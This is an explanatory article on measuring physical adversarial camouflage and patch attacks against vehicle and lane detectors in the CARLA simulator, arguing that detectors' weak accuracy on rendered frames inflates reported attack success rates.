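# How a detector's weakness on simulator images distorts reported attack success rates

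## How a physical attack is tested in a driving simulator

A physical adversarial attack on a driving system changes a physical object, such as by repainting a car or putting a sticker on a road sign, so that the software misreads the camera images. Researchers often measure these attacks in a driving simulator. They put the altered object in a virtual street, photograph it with a virtual camera and count how often an object detector misses it in the pictures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of failures that they credit to the attack.

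The detector under attack, called the victim, is usually trained on real photographs. Images from a simulator, called rendered frames, look different enough that the victim may miss many unaltered cars. The attack's reported success rate can include those misses.

### What a detector outputs

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, called boxes, each with a class ("car", "person") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors tend to produce many low-scoring boxes, so the user picks a confidence threshold, often 0.5, and discards every box that scores below it.

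A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box around the object closely enough. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is 20 pixels too far to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If it is 40 pixels too far, the IoU drops to 0.43. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, only the first prediction counts as a detection.

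Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector found. Suppose a set of frames contains four cars and the detector returns five "car" boxes. Here they are from most to least confident, with precision and recall worked out afresh as each box joins the list:

| Confidence | What the box covers | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
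| 0.95 | first car | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | second car | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | a billboard | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | third car | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | first car again | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The last box counts as an error even though it covers a car, because each true object can match only one prediction. No box covers the fourth car. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the detector keeps four boxes and scores 0.75 on both measures.

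Average precision (AP) doesn't depend on one threshold because it uses the whole list. For each level of recall, it takes the best precision available at that level or beyond, then averages these values. In the example, the first two quarters of recall get 1.00, the third gets 0.75, and the last gets 0 because the detector never reaches it, so AP is 0.69. Some tools sample the curve at 11 fixed points and would give 0.68. AP50 is AP with an IoU cut-off of 0.5, and mAP50 is the mean of AP50 over several classes.

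The literature confuses two different thresholds of 0.5, one for confidence and one for IoU. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a large simulator benchmark of physical attacks, describes the 0.5 in mAP50 as a confidence threshold, but it is the IoU cut-off. The paper makes a good case for recall as the main measure in attack tests, since one minus recall is the share of objects missed. AP also changes when the detector puts false boxes elsewhere in the scene, which may have little to do with the attacked car. The detection rate, which is closely related to recall, is the share of target objects that the victim detects, or the share of frames containing the target in which the victim detects it.

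### Patches and camouflage

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) separates digital attacks, which alter the pixels of an image directly, from physical attacks, which alter the object before the camera captures it. Physical attacks are harder because the pattern has to keep working as the light, the distance and the camera change.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that covers a limited area, such as a poster on a car door. A vehicle camouflage is a texture that covers most or all of the bodywork. A camera on the car's right cannot see a patch on the left door, but it can see camouflage that covers both sides. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for painting the whole car. For both patches and camouflage,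 an optimisation procedure chooses the pattern to make a detector fail. Paint that was not optimised for this purpose can also make a detector fail, as discussed below.

### Why the tests happen in CARLA

Most of this work uses the CARLA simulator, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues released as open-source software with free digital streets, buildings and vehicles (*CARLA*, 2017). It runs on Unreal Engine 4, a video game engine. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists CARLA's selling points as configurable city and highway scenes, changing weather and a day-night cycle.

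*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* singles out those features, along with street maps that already include traffic lights, stop signs and lane markings.

The most obvious reason to test in a simulator is cost. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, call real-world experiments too expensive and sometimes impossible. Lyu and colleagues did run a real-world test, for which they printed their camouflage, stuck it to a full-size Audi, built a six-camera rig and collected 150 samples for each of three paint schemes. Many groups use toy cars instead, such as the 1:24 models in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025). In CARLA, Lian and colleagues rendered 7,200 frames for every attack, covering ten weather conditions, eight compass directions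 and five distances. Simulation is also safer, at least when the test involves a moving car that is supposed to brake for an object the attack hides from its detector.

Repeatability is the better scientific reason for using a simulator. Outdoors, the light changes while the experimenter repaints the car, and the camera never returns to exactly the same spot. In a simulator, the experimenter can produce pairs of frames with the same scene, camera and light that differ only in the patch or texture. If the detector finds the car in one frame and misses it in the other, the patch or texture caused the miss. *AdvScene* (2026), which works with reconstructions of real scenes, acknowledges that simulators offer this advantage in control.

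Simulator tests are less realistic than real-world tests. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) notes that simulators have few vehicle models and ready-made scenes, and that these differ from real vehicles and scenes.

### One test from start to finish

The 2020 experiment by Wu and colleagues is a simple example that includes every part of a simulator test. They attacked Light-Head R-CNN, a detector trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They used the detector in the simulator unchanged.

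1. **Place the object.** They put a car in a CARLA scene and fixed 96 camera positions around it: 24 directions at each of four distances, from 5 to 15 metres.
2. **Render the clean frames.** The car wore plain black paint, and the virtual camera took one picture from each position.
3. **Render the attacked frames.** They replaced the black paint with the adversarial texture, a mosaic of coloured blocks, and took the pictures again from the same positions.
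4. **Run the victim.** For each picture they kept the highest confidence score that the detector gave to any "car" box.
5. **Count the failures.** A score below 0.5 meant that the detector had missed the car.

The victim detector found the black car in 91% of the pictures and the attacked car in 39%. (Wu and colleagues call this figure "precision", but it is a detection rate.) They also tried unoptimised mosaics with randomly chosen colours, and detection fell to 57%. Random mosaics therefore produced 34 of the 52 percentage points of the drop. Without random textures as a control, readers would have attributed the whole drop to the optimised pattern.

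In step 3, some experimenters render the object with a plain green placeholder and paste the patch over it afterwards. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) argues that an error of a couple of pixels in locating the placeholder can change the patch's appearance from frame to frame, that a pasted patch doesn't respond properly to the light in the scene, and that this inconsistency makes attacks look stronger than they are. The paper's system instead renders the texture in the engine along with everything else.

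### What moves the number

The attack itself matters, of course. Lyu and colleagues tested several published textures on one car in CARLA. Their main victim was BEVFormer-base, a network that merges six camera views into a map seen from above and places three-dimensional boxes on it. After some extra training on rendered frames, it reached an AP of 0.618 on the car in normal paint. An adversarial patch brought that to 0.601, which is hardly an effect, and their own camouflage brought it to 0.191. The comparison flatters the camouflage somewhat, since they took the rival textures as released and did not re-optimise them for this set-up. (AP here matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU, so these values aren't comparable with AP50.)

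The rendering also affects the result. Phute and colleagues put an older camouflage called FCA on a simulated Audi and ran the detector DETR on it. The mAP50 was 1.00 at clear noon, meaning the camouflage had no effect, and 0.00 at dusk with the same paint and camera position. Less direct evidence comes from outside the simulator. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates about 10% lower on a 1:18 scale model than in CARLA, and attributes the difference mainly to the mismatch between CARLA's scenes and the physical ones. A scale model wrapped in printed film also differs from a simulated car in other ways, so the rendering may not explain the whole difference.

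The result also depends on how well the victim detector works on rendered frames, which is the concern here. Domain shift, a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on, can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (Lim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained on real driving clips scored 52.2 mAP on real frames and 24.8 on simulator reconstructions of the same scenes, although imperfect alignment of the reconstructions contributed to the drop.

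Lyu and colleagues ran into the same problem, and their results from before and after the extra training show how it changes an attack score. Before it, BEVFormer-base had an AP of only 0.309 on the normally painted car, and the camouflage cut this to 0.080. After it, the camouflage cut AP from 0.618 to 0.191. The absolute drop was nearly twice as large after retraining (0.427 against 0.229), but the percentage drop was slightly smaller (69% against 74%), so whether the retrained detector looks more or less vulnerable depends on which measure is used.

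ASR is commonly computed as the fraction of frames in which the victim fails to detect the target under attack. Phute and colleagues point out that this assumes the victim would detect the target in every frame without the attack. In 14 of their 100 simulated set-ups, the victim missed the object with no attack present. They excluded those and counted 40 successes in the remaining 86, or 47%. Counting every missed object as a success would have given 54%. They attribute the 14 failures to weather and camera path, and some of those conditions would probably make a detector miss objects in real photographs too, so a weak clean baseline (the victim's performance on the same scenes with no attack) doesn't by itself prove domain shift.

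Suppose a victim detector is run on 100 rendered frames of a car in ordinary paint and misses the car in 40. The experimenter applies a camouflage and renders the same frames again, and the detector now misses the car in 55. A paper could report a success rate of 55%, the share of camouflaged frames in which the detector missed the car. It could also count only the 60 frames in which the detector originally found the car. If the 40 original misses all stayed misses, the detector now misses the car in 15 of those 60, a success rate of 25%. Or the paper could subtract and report an effect of 15 percentage points. All three figures are counted correctly, but a reader who sees only the 55% can't tell that the detector missed the car in 40 frames before the camouflage was applied.

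Suppose also that the same detector misses only 5 of 100 comparable cars in photographs. On the simplest accounting, 35 of the 55 failures then come from the rendered images and 15 from the camouflage. Even those 15 were measured on a detector that already missed many cars without the camouflage. If a detector found 95 of the clean cars, the same camouflage might make it miss 5 more or 50 more, and this test can't show which.

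## Measuring how much accuracy a detector loses on rendered frames

To work out that 35 of those 55 failures came from the rendered images, the experimenter had to know how often the same detector misses comparable cars in photographs. The experimenter has to measure that separately, before anyone runs an attack. The clean loss is the detector's score on photographs minus its score on comparable rendered frames, with no patch or camouflage in either.

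Making the real and rendered scenes comparable is the hard part, because accuracy also depends on what is in the scene and how it is lit. A detector does better on three parked cars in sunshine than on a crowded junction at dusk, whether the images come from a camera or a simulator. The strongest design rebuilds photographed scenes in the simulator and runs the victim detector on both versions.

### Rebuilding photographed scenes

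Lim and colleagues did this with recordings of daytime city driving in South Korea. The recordings came from five cameras, a laser scanner and a satellite positioning receiver, and included labelled boxes around the vehicles. The MORAI simulator has virtual copies ("digital twins") of two of the districts, Sangam and Pangyo, with roads, buildings and terrain modelled on the real ones. Rebuilding a clip took three steps:

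1. **Locate the drive.** They converted the car's satellite track to the simulator's map coordinates and threw out any clip with even one frame outside the virtual districts. That left 168 clips, about 30,000 frames.
2. **Replace the vehicles.** The simulator has a limited library of vehicle models. For each real car, bus or truck, their software shortlisted the five models closest in size and took the one that looked most similar. It lined up the corner nearest the laser scanner, because the scanner measures that corner directly and the labeller has to estimate the rest.
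3. **Align the sensors.** The recordings didn't say where on the car the sensors sat. The software searched for the position that made the real and simulated boxes agree best, then corrected height and tilt by matching the ground.

They then took three detectors that estimate three-dimensional boxes from camera images and had learned from real clips of the same districts. FCOS3D looks at one camera image at a time, while DETR3D and PETR combine several. Each detector saw the validation clips in three versions: the real frames, the MORAI renderings, and renderings that a diffusion model had repainted to look like photographs. (A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step. This one used the rendering, a depth map and a map of object classes as guides.) The scores are mAP:

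| Detector | Real frames | Rendered frames | Repainted frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 52.2 | 24.8 | 32.0 |
| DETR3D | 53.4 | 30.8 | 37.0 |
| PETR | 60.4 | 31.1 | 35.5 |

The detectors' scores on rendered frames were only 48% to 58% of their scores on real frames. Harder scenes can't explain the drop, because the street and traffic are roughly the same in each version, and Lim and colleagues scored every version against the same labels, the boxes from the real recording.

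Lim and colleagues acknowledge a different problem with scoring against the real boxes. A detector that correctly finds a simulated car is penalised if that car stands half a metre from where the real one stood. Even after alignment, the corners of the real and simulated boxes were 0.565 metres apart on average, and their outlines in the image had an average IoU of 0.60. Some of this comes from substituted vehicles of slightly the wrong size. The mAP here follows the rules of nuScenes, a large driving dataset, and averages the results of accepting detections within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres of the true centre. Errors of half a metre matter at the strictest of these limits, and would matter even more in a test with two-dimensional boxes and an IoU cut-off of 0.5, where a perfect detection of the simulated car could often fail.

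The repainted frames give a rough idea of how much of the loss is due to appearance, because repainting changes how a vehicle looks but leaves it roughly where it was. Repainting recovered 7.2 points for FCOS3D, 6.2 for DETR3D and 4.4 for PETR, or between 15% and 27% of what each had lost. Appearance probably accounts for a larger share than this, because the repainted frames still differ from photographs and the diffusion model can garble an object. To measure the loss due to misalignment, an experimenter could score the rendered frames again using the simulator's own boxes. Any increase in the score would be due to the mismatch between the two sets of boxes.

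Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, avoided most of the misalignment by using neural rendering, in which a network learns a scene from recorded images and then draws it from any viewpoint. They held back some of the nuScenes images, rendered the scene from the same viewpoints and ran detectors on both versions. They could use the same labels for both without replacing any vehicle with a similar one. FCOS3D still lost more than half its mAP. BEVFormer, the multi-camera network that Lyu and colleagues attacked, lost the least of the three detectors tested. So poor appearance alone can halve a detector's score, although the blurs and smears of neural rendering differ from the too-clean surfaces of a game engine.

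Lindström and colleagues also measured whether a detector makes the same mistakes on real and rendered frames. They treated its boxes on the real frames as the truth and scored its boxes on the rendered frames against them, then swapped the roles and averaged the two scores. Agreement fell as they included objects farther away. This measurement is worth copying in an attack test because a detector can have the same average accuracy on both sets of frames but make different errors. If it finds 90 of 100 cars in the photographs and 90 in the renderings, it may have missed the same ten cars both times or a different ten each time.

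### Virtual KITTI and the loss that disappeared

Earlier matched comparisons reached a much more cheerful conclusion. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, rebuilt five videos from KITTI, a German driving dataset, in the Unity game engine. They called the result Virtual KITTI. They ran a detector trained on real images over both versions, followed by tracking software that links detections of the same car from frame to frame. Cabon, Murray and Humenberger (2020), in *Virtual KITTI 2*, repeated the experiment with a newer detector and better graphics. These are averages over the five videos, with the one tracker that both teams used:

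| Measure | Real, 2016 | Virtual, 2016 | Real, 2020 | Virtual, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking accuracy | 81.7% | 82.2% | 91.5% | 91.2% |
| Recall | 88.1% | 86.7% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| Overlap with the true box | 85.7% | 78.9% | 90.6% | 82.6% |

Tracking accuracy, which combines misses, false alarms and mixed-up identities, differs by less than one percentage point between real and virtual video. But both teams chose the tracker's settings separately for each pair of videos, and Gaidon and colleagues say their procedure maximises performance on both versions while minimising the difference between them. The small gap therefore shows that a tracker can perform similarly on real and virtual video, but not how much accuracy an untuned detector loses.

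Recall is closer to what an attack test needs, and in 2020 it fell by 3.7 points. The share of cars missed roughly doubled, from 3.4% on the real videos to 7.1% on the virtual ones, but tracking accuracy barely moved because the virtual videos also produced fewer false alarms. The loss of recall varied a lot between scenes. On a forest road, recall fell from 99.0% to 92.7%, while at a busy junction filmed by a stationary camera it didn't fall at all.

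### Do lane detectors lose less?

In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested lane detection systems on CARLA frames with their LanEvil++ benchmark. They describe the gap between simulated and real images as a minor drop of 2% to 5% in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Lane detection therefore appears barely affected compared with detectors that lose half their mAP.

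Their own results for real-trained victims are much worse. They trained one lane detector, LaneATT, separately on three sets of photographs and tested each version on its own real test set and on LanEvil++. The last column gives the F1 after extra training on CARLA frames:

| Training photographs | F1 on real test set | F1 on LanEvil++ | F1 on LanEvil++ after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuSimple | 96.8 | 48.3 | 62.9 |
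| CULane | 76.7 | 56.0 | 68.4 |
| LLAMAS | 93.7 | 58.3 | 67.0 |

The detectors trained on real images lost between 21 and 48 points on rendered frames. The figure of 2% to 5% fits better with the results in the opposite direction, where LaneATT was trained on CARLA frames and tested on photographs. It scored 5 to 7 points below the version trained on photographs, and 1 to 3 points below after fine-tuning on 100 real images.

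The larger drops also reflect more than the switch to rendered frames. About 36,000 of the 50,000 test frames contain what Zhang and colleagues call an environmental illusion, such as a shadow or tyre mark that resembles a lane line. *LanEvil* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that such illusions cut LaneATT's accuracy by 7 to 14 points on 1,400 real images. Even the detectors with extra CARLA training stayed below 70 on LanEvil++, so the frames are hard even for detectors trained on the simulator. The 9 to 15 points gained from the extra training are a better guess at the loss from unfamiliarity with CARLA, though the detectors also learned CARLA's road layouts and camera position from that training.

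Better evidence that the loss depends on the task comes from Lindström and colleagues, who also tested a network that maps lane dividers, road edges and crossings. It lost less accuracy than the object detectors did. They attribute this to the renderer, which often draws the static parts of a scene more accurately than the moving ones. That explanation may not apply to a game engine, which draws cars and roads the same way. This is only my guess, so a comparison of two depth-estimation methods in Virtual KITTI 2 is safer to rely on.

 

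Cabon and colleagues ran a stereo matcher, which estimates depth by comparing images from two side-by-side cameras. Its average error rate was almost identical on the real and virtual videos. They also ran a network that estimates depth from single images. On one scene, its relative error was 0.11 on the real video, 0.16 on the original Virtual KITTI and 0.23 on the newer version with better graphics. A likely explanation is that a stereo matcher only matches two images in the same style, whereas the single-image network relies on what roads and cars looked like in its training photographs.

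The newer graphics looked more realistic but gave a worse result, so how realistic frames look to people is a poor guide to the clean loss. The same applies to LanEvil++, whose frames a hundred people rated 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness, against 3.98 for photographs.

### Three causes of a low clean score

A victim detector may score badly on clean rendered frames because of the simulator's appearance, but also because the scenes are harder or the simulator's labels are wrong for the purpose.

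Scene content can greatly affect accuracy even when the appearance stays the same. Qiao, Cao and Liu (2025), in *nuCarla*, trained four detectors from scratch on CARLA frames, so the renderer was the same in training and testing. The detectors scored between 0.75 and 0.81 mAP on the seven CARLA maps used in training. They scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on two new maps, one a dense city and the other a large open area with many road users in view. Distance has an even larger effect. In one test by Lim and colleagues, DETR3D scored 86.9 mAP on real vehicles within 15 metres and 29.9 on those 30 to 50 metres away. A simulator test that places its target car at 40 metres would therefore have a weak clean baseline even if the rendering were perfect.

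A detector's recall on rendered frames also varies with viewpoint and weather. In Virtual KITTI 2, turning the camera by 30 degrees lowered recall by about one point, and adding fog lowered it by 73 points.

A simulator stores the position of every object, including cars hidden behind buildings. Qiao and colleagues point out that an experimenter can't simply label every vehicle as a true object. The detector will always miss a labeled car that no camera can see, with or without a patch.

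CARLA also has the opposite fault. Some parked vehicles in its ready-made maps are part of the scenery and have no labels. When a detector finds one, the detection counts as a false alarm, which lowers AP. Qiao and colleagues had to edit CARLA's source code to remove these vehicles.

Simulator boxes and human-drawn boxes can also differ in where their edges fall. Gaidon and colleagues note that people tend to draw boxes slightly larger than the car, by margins that vary from person to person. They attribute most of the lower overlap on their virtual videos to inconsistent human labels of hidden and cut-off cars. *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025) addresses a related bias in laser-scanner data by testing shrunken versions of CARLA's boxes, because the originals stay full size however little of the vehicle the sensor can see.

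### Telling the causes apart

The labels are the easiest part to fix, so it makes sense to start with them. CARLA has a second type of virtual camera that paints every object in its own colour. Qiao and colleagues placed one at the exact position of each ordinary camera and kept only the vehicles that appeared in at least one view. A vehicle with only a few visible pixels would pass that filter, so an attack test needs a stricter one. Gaidon and colleagues ignored cars smaller than 25 pixels and estimated how hidden each car was by dividing its visible pixels by the area of its box. They set the cut-offs to match the human labels in KITTI as closely as possible.

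The experimenter should apply the same filter to the photographs and the rendered frames. If the score then rises sharply on rendered frames but hardly changes on photographs, the simulator's labels accounted for much of the gap between the two scores.

The next step is to compare cars of similar size in the image. Distance in metres works only if the cameras match. A car 1.5 metres tall and 30 metres away is 32 pixels tall in a frame that is 1,280 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view, the camera settings of LanEvil++. With a 60-degree field of view it is 55 pixels tall. When the cameras do match, distance bands are enough, as in this invented example:

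| Distance | Detection rate in photographs | Share of cars in photographs | Share of cars in rendered frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 m | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| 15–30 m | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 30–50 m | 50% | 20% | 50% |

The victim finds 81.5% of the cars in the photographs. If it did as well at each distance in the simulator as in the photographs, it would find 68% of the simulated cars, because more of them are far away. Suppose it actually finds 55%. Distance then accounts for 13.5 points of the loss, and the other 13 have some other cause. The same calculation works for weather, time of day or the side of the car facing the camera, as long as each group contains enough cars.

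The experimenter then has to look at a random sample of the misses, and 100 is enough to show the main patterns. For each miss, the experimenter checks whether a person can see the car, whether the true box is in the right place, and whether the victim produced a box that failed the scoring criteria for class, position or confidence. Qiao and colleagues describe a missed fire engine, backlit and partly behind a statue, that people could barely see either. If the remaining misses are large, visible, correctly labelled cars that the victim detects in similar photographs, appearance is the most likely cause.

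### When there are no matching photographs

Most attack tests use invented CARLA scenes, so no matching photographs exist. The usual fallback is to run the victim detector on public labelled photographs that it didn't train on, selecting cars similar in size, visibility and lighting to those in the rendered frames.

The weakness of this method is that the measured loss depends heavily on which real photographs are used. All three LaneATT detectors ran on the same LanEvil++ frames. The one trained on CULane appeared to lose the least, 21 points against 35 for LLAMAS, yet it scored lower in the simulator than the LLAMAS version. Its loss looks small because its real test set is hard, which lowers the score it starts from. About 72% of CULane's images show difficult conditions such as heavy traffic or glare. Selecting similar cars reduces this problem, but no selection removes every difference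 between two sets of scenes.

Another option is to run a detector trained on CARLA over the same rendered frames. If it finds nearly all the cars, then the cars are detectable, and bad labels can't be the main reason for the victim's misses. But its score doesn't measure how well the victim would do on photographs.

An experimenter also cannot use a published figure for detectors trained on simulator images and tested on real ones. When Lim and colleagues trained FCOS3D on their rendered frames, it scored 6.9 mAP on photographs, against 37.6 after training on the real clips. That is a loss of more than 80%, compared with about half in the opposite direction, which is the one that matters for an attack test. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) also reports a loss when going from simulator to real images. On roadside photographs, the boxes of a CARLA-trained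 detector had an average IoU of 0.54 with the true ones, against 0.80 for the same model trained on ordinary photographs.

Image similarity can be measured without labels. One measure, FID, compares two sets of images by the features that a neural network extracts from them. Lindström and colleagues found that FID tracks the accuracy loss well, but it doesn't measure how large the loss is. Repainting the MORAI frames lowered their FID from 101 to 13, where lower means more similar to the real images, but the detectors still scored 31% to 41% below their real-frame mAP.

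A small matched set of real and simulated images is feasible for many attack tests. The target is usually a single car, and Wu and colleagues photographed theirs from only 96 virtual positions. An experimenter could park a similar car in an open space, photograph it in ordinary paint from the same distances and angles, and build a plain copy of that space in the simulator. This would directly measure the accuracy loss in the basic case, though not in rain, dusk or heavy traffic. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with 50 pairs of frames from a miniature road and its CARLA counterpart. LaneATT's accuracy was 69.6% on the real frames and 71.1% on the simulated ones.

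Estimates from small image sets are uncertain. With 50 independent images and a detection rate of 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. Pairing helps because the experimenter can count the cars that the victim detects only in the photograph and subtract those it detects only in the rendering. If 96 pairs include 12 of the first kind and 2 of the second, the clean loss is 10 in 96, or about 10 percentage points.

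## Testing detectors trained on real images without changing them

The simplest way to choose a detector to attack is to download one already trained on photographs, usually from the COCO dataset, and run it unchanged on CARLA frames. Wu and colleagues did this in 2020, and most later papers on vehicle camouflage did the same.

The main advantage of a detector trained on real images is that anyone can download the same weights other people use, so two groups can test different camouflages on an identical detector. It has also learned nothing from the simulator. A detector with extra training on CARLA frames may have learned CARLA's particular car models and roads, and could recognise a camouflaged car from details that no real street has. However, a detector trained on COCO resembles one in a real car less than "trained on real images" suggests, because COCO contains everyday photographs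 and not dashcam footage.

The main disadvantage is that the rendering may cause some of the misses under attack. Running the detector on clean frames identifies the cars it misses even without an attack, but not the cars it barely detects, which almost any unusual paint would make it miss.

### Clean scores in the early camouflage papers

Wu and colleagues started from a clean detection rate of 91%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, tested a camouflage called DAS on four COCO-trained detectors. They put a car at 155 points in CARLA and took 100 pictures at each, from eight directions and at distances of 5 to 20 (presumably metres). They kept 3,000 of the 15,500 pictures for testing. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA*, used the same set of pictures to test a camouflage that covers the whole body of the car except the windows, tyres and lights.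 Both papers print the clean scores:

| Detector | Clean car | DAS camouflage | FCA camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 92.1% | 72.6% | 32.1% |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2% | 70.2% | 30.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0% | 62.1% | 34.0% |
| SSD | 81.5% | 65.8% | 28.7% |

If these are shares of cars found, SSD missed 18% of the clean cars and 34% of those with the DAS camouflage. More than half of its misses under DAS could therefore have happened without the attack. Under FCA, the same 18% is about a quarter of the misses. Misses on clean cars distort the raw failure count most when the attack is weak.

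The scores are hard to compare with those in other papers. Both papers call their measure P@0.5, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues define as the percentage of correct detections at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Wu and colleagues use almost the same name for their detection rate, which depends on the confidence score instead, and neither measure is AP50.

The clean scores in *FCA* may also have been copied from the earlier paper instead of measured again. They match that paper's to two decimal places for all four detectors, and so do the scores of three rival camouflages. Both teams could have got the same scores by running identical weights on identical pictures, but for DAS on SSD, *FCA* prints 68.81 where the earlier paper has 65.81, which looks like a copying error. If the clean scores were copied too, they were measured on another team's installation of the detectors, and any difference between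 the two installations would be counted as part of the attack's effect.

The camera angles matter more. The pictures were taken at pitch angles of 22.5, 45, 67.5 and 90 degrees. If 90 degrees means straight down, as it normally does for a camera, every picture shows the car from above, and some show it from directly overhead. A dashboard camera 1.5 metres above the road would view a car 10 metres ahead almost horizontally. The results are closer to a test of surveillance cameras, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues mention as their reason for choosing cars as the target.

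Wang, Liu and colleagues also attacked image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without drawing a box. One of them, VGG-19, labelled the clean car correctly in only 40.6% of rendered frames, and the camouflage reduced this to 30.2%. Counting every wrong answer as a success would give an attack success rate of 70%, although the classifier was already wrong in 59% of frames with the clean car.

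Detectors can also score low on clean photographs. The same team printed its camouflage, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs. Faster R-CNN scored 68.1% on the toy without camouflage, well below its 86.0% on the rendered car. Photographs of a toy car are a poor substitute for the matched photographs needed to measure the clean loss, because the detector may have trouble with the toy itself.

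### Forty-eight detectors on the same frames

These papers each tested one to four detectors. The DCI dataset, an earlier CARLA benchmark, covered three detectors and three attacks. PADetBench, the benchmark by Lian and colleagues, covers 48 detectors and 23 attacks, of which eight are for vehicles, twelve for people and three for traffic signs. Its detectors were all trained on COCO and come from the public toolbox MMDetection.

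The 7,200 frames for each attack vary in weather, direction, distance, object (three), camera height (two) and location (three). Lian and colleagues rendered the same combinations with the clean object and with random noise on its surface, so every attacked frame has a matching clean frame. The set is less varied than its size suggests, because with three objects in three locations, many frames are nearly the same. A detector that has trouble with one of the cars will have trouble with it in up to 2,400 frames.

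A vehicle camouflage called ACTIVE was the strongest attack on most detectors. These are some of the results, with recall at an IoU cut-off of 0.5:

| Detector | Clean recall | Recall under ACTIVE | Clean AP50 | AP50 under ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | 74.6% | 23.2% | 63.6% | 4.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 84.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 14.1% |
| VarifocalNet | 97.7% | 48.6% | 87.4% | 20.5% |
| RetinaNet | 98.0% | 76.4% | 85.0% | 34.9% |
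| DDQ | 98.3% | 97.2% | 80.9% | 45.7% |
| YOLOv5 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| YOLOv6 | 98.5% | 96.8% | 90.7% | 74.7% |

Forty of the 48 detectors have a recall above 90% on the clean cars, and the median is 96%. The detectors that Lim and colleagues ran on their reconstructed streets did much worse, with their scores halved, but they had to place boxes in three dimensions and find many vehicles at up to 50 metres. Lian and colleagues have no matching photographs, so their tables give the clean baseline but not how much lower it is than recall on real images.

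The recall figures probably also overstate how well the detectors perform, because a box can count as a detection even when its confidence is very low. ACTIVE lowers DDQ's recall by only one point but its AP50 by 35. The rest of the scene is the same in both sets of frames, so the most likely explanation is that DDQ still puts a box around the camouflaged car, but with such low confidence that wrong boxes rank above it. Driving software that discards low-scoring boxes could therefore miss a car that counts as detected in the recall table.

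The attack success rate therefore depends heavily on whether it is calculated from recall or AP50. Lian and colleagues define it as the percentage of the clean score that the attack removes. Averaged over the 48 detectors, ACTIVE's success rate is 29% with recall and 54% with AP50. They write that some attacks, such as ACTIVE, exceed 70%. In their recall table, the highest rate for any vehicle attack is 69%, for ACTIVE on DETR. With AP50, ACTIVE exceeds 70% on nine detectors.

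### Do detectors with weak clean recall look easier to attack?

ACTIVE tends to succeed more often against detectors with lower clean recall. Its average success rate is 58% on the eight detectors with a clean recall below 90%, against 23% on the other forty. The correlation between clean recall and ACTIVE's success rate, calculated from the benchmark's tables, is about −0.7, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation is about −0.6 when AP50 replaces recall.

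Much of this correlation comes from those eight detectors. Seven are Faster R-CNN or close variants of it and the eighth is DETR, so they are far from eight independent pieces of evidence. Among the other forty detectors, the correlation shrinks to about −0.3. VarifocalNet and DDQ have nearly the same clean recall, but ACTIVE cuts VarifocalNet's recall by half and DDQ's by 1%.

The success rate compares each detector with its own clean score, so the two numbers don't simply count the same misses. Faster R-CNN misses 15% of the clean cars and 73% of the camouflaged ones. Even if it missed all the same cars again under camouflage, 58 percentage points of new failures would remain. YOLOv6 misses 1.5% of clean cars and 3.2% of camouflaged ones, so nearly half of its failures under attack could have happened without the camouflage. The raw failure count can therefore mislead when an attack has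 little effect, even if the detector does well on clean images.

Rendering may weaken some detectors in a way that makes them easier to attack. The correlation fits this idea, and so does the drop in Faster R-CNN's recall to 48% with random noise alone on the car. But the correlation would also appear if those detectors were worse on photographs as much as in CARLA. The 48 detectors differ in design, size and length of training, and any of these could affect both clean recall and resistance to camouflage.

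An experimenter would need to run the same detectors on matched photographs to separate the two explanations. If the success rate followed the clean loss, rendering would be a plausible cause. If it followed the score on photographs just as closely, the detectors' general quality would explain the pattern without any effect from the simulator. Photographs of a car with the printed camouflage would be even more useful, because they would show whether Faster R-CNN is also the easiest detector to fool outside CARLA.

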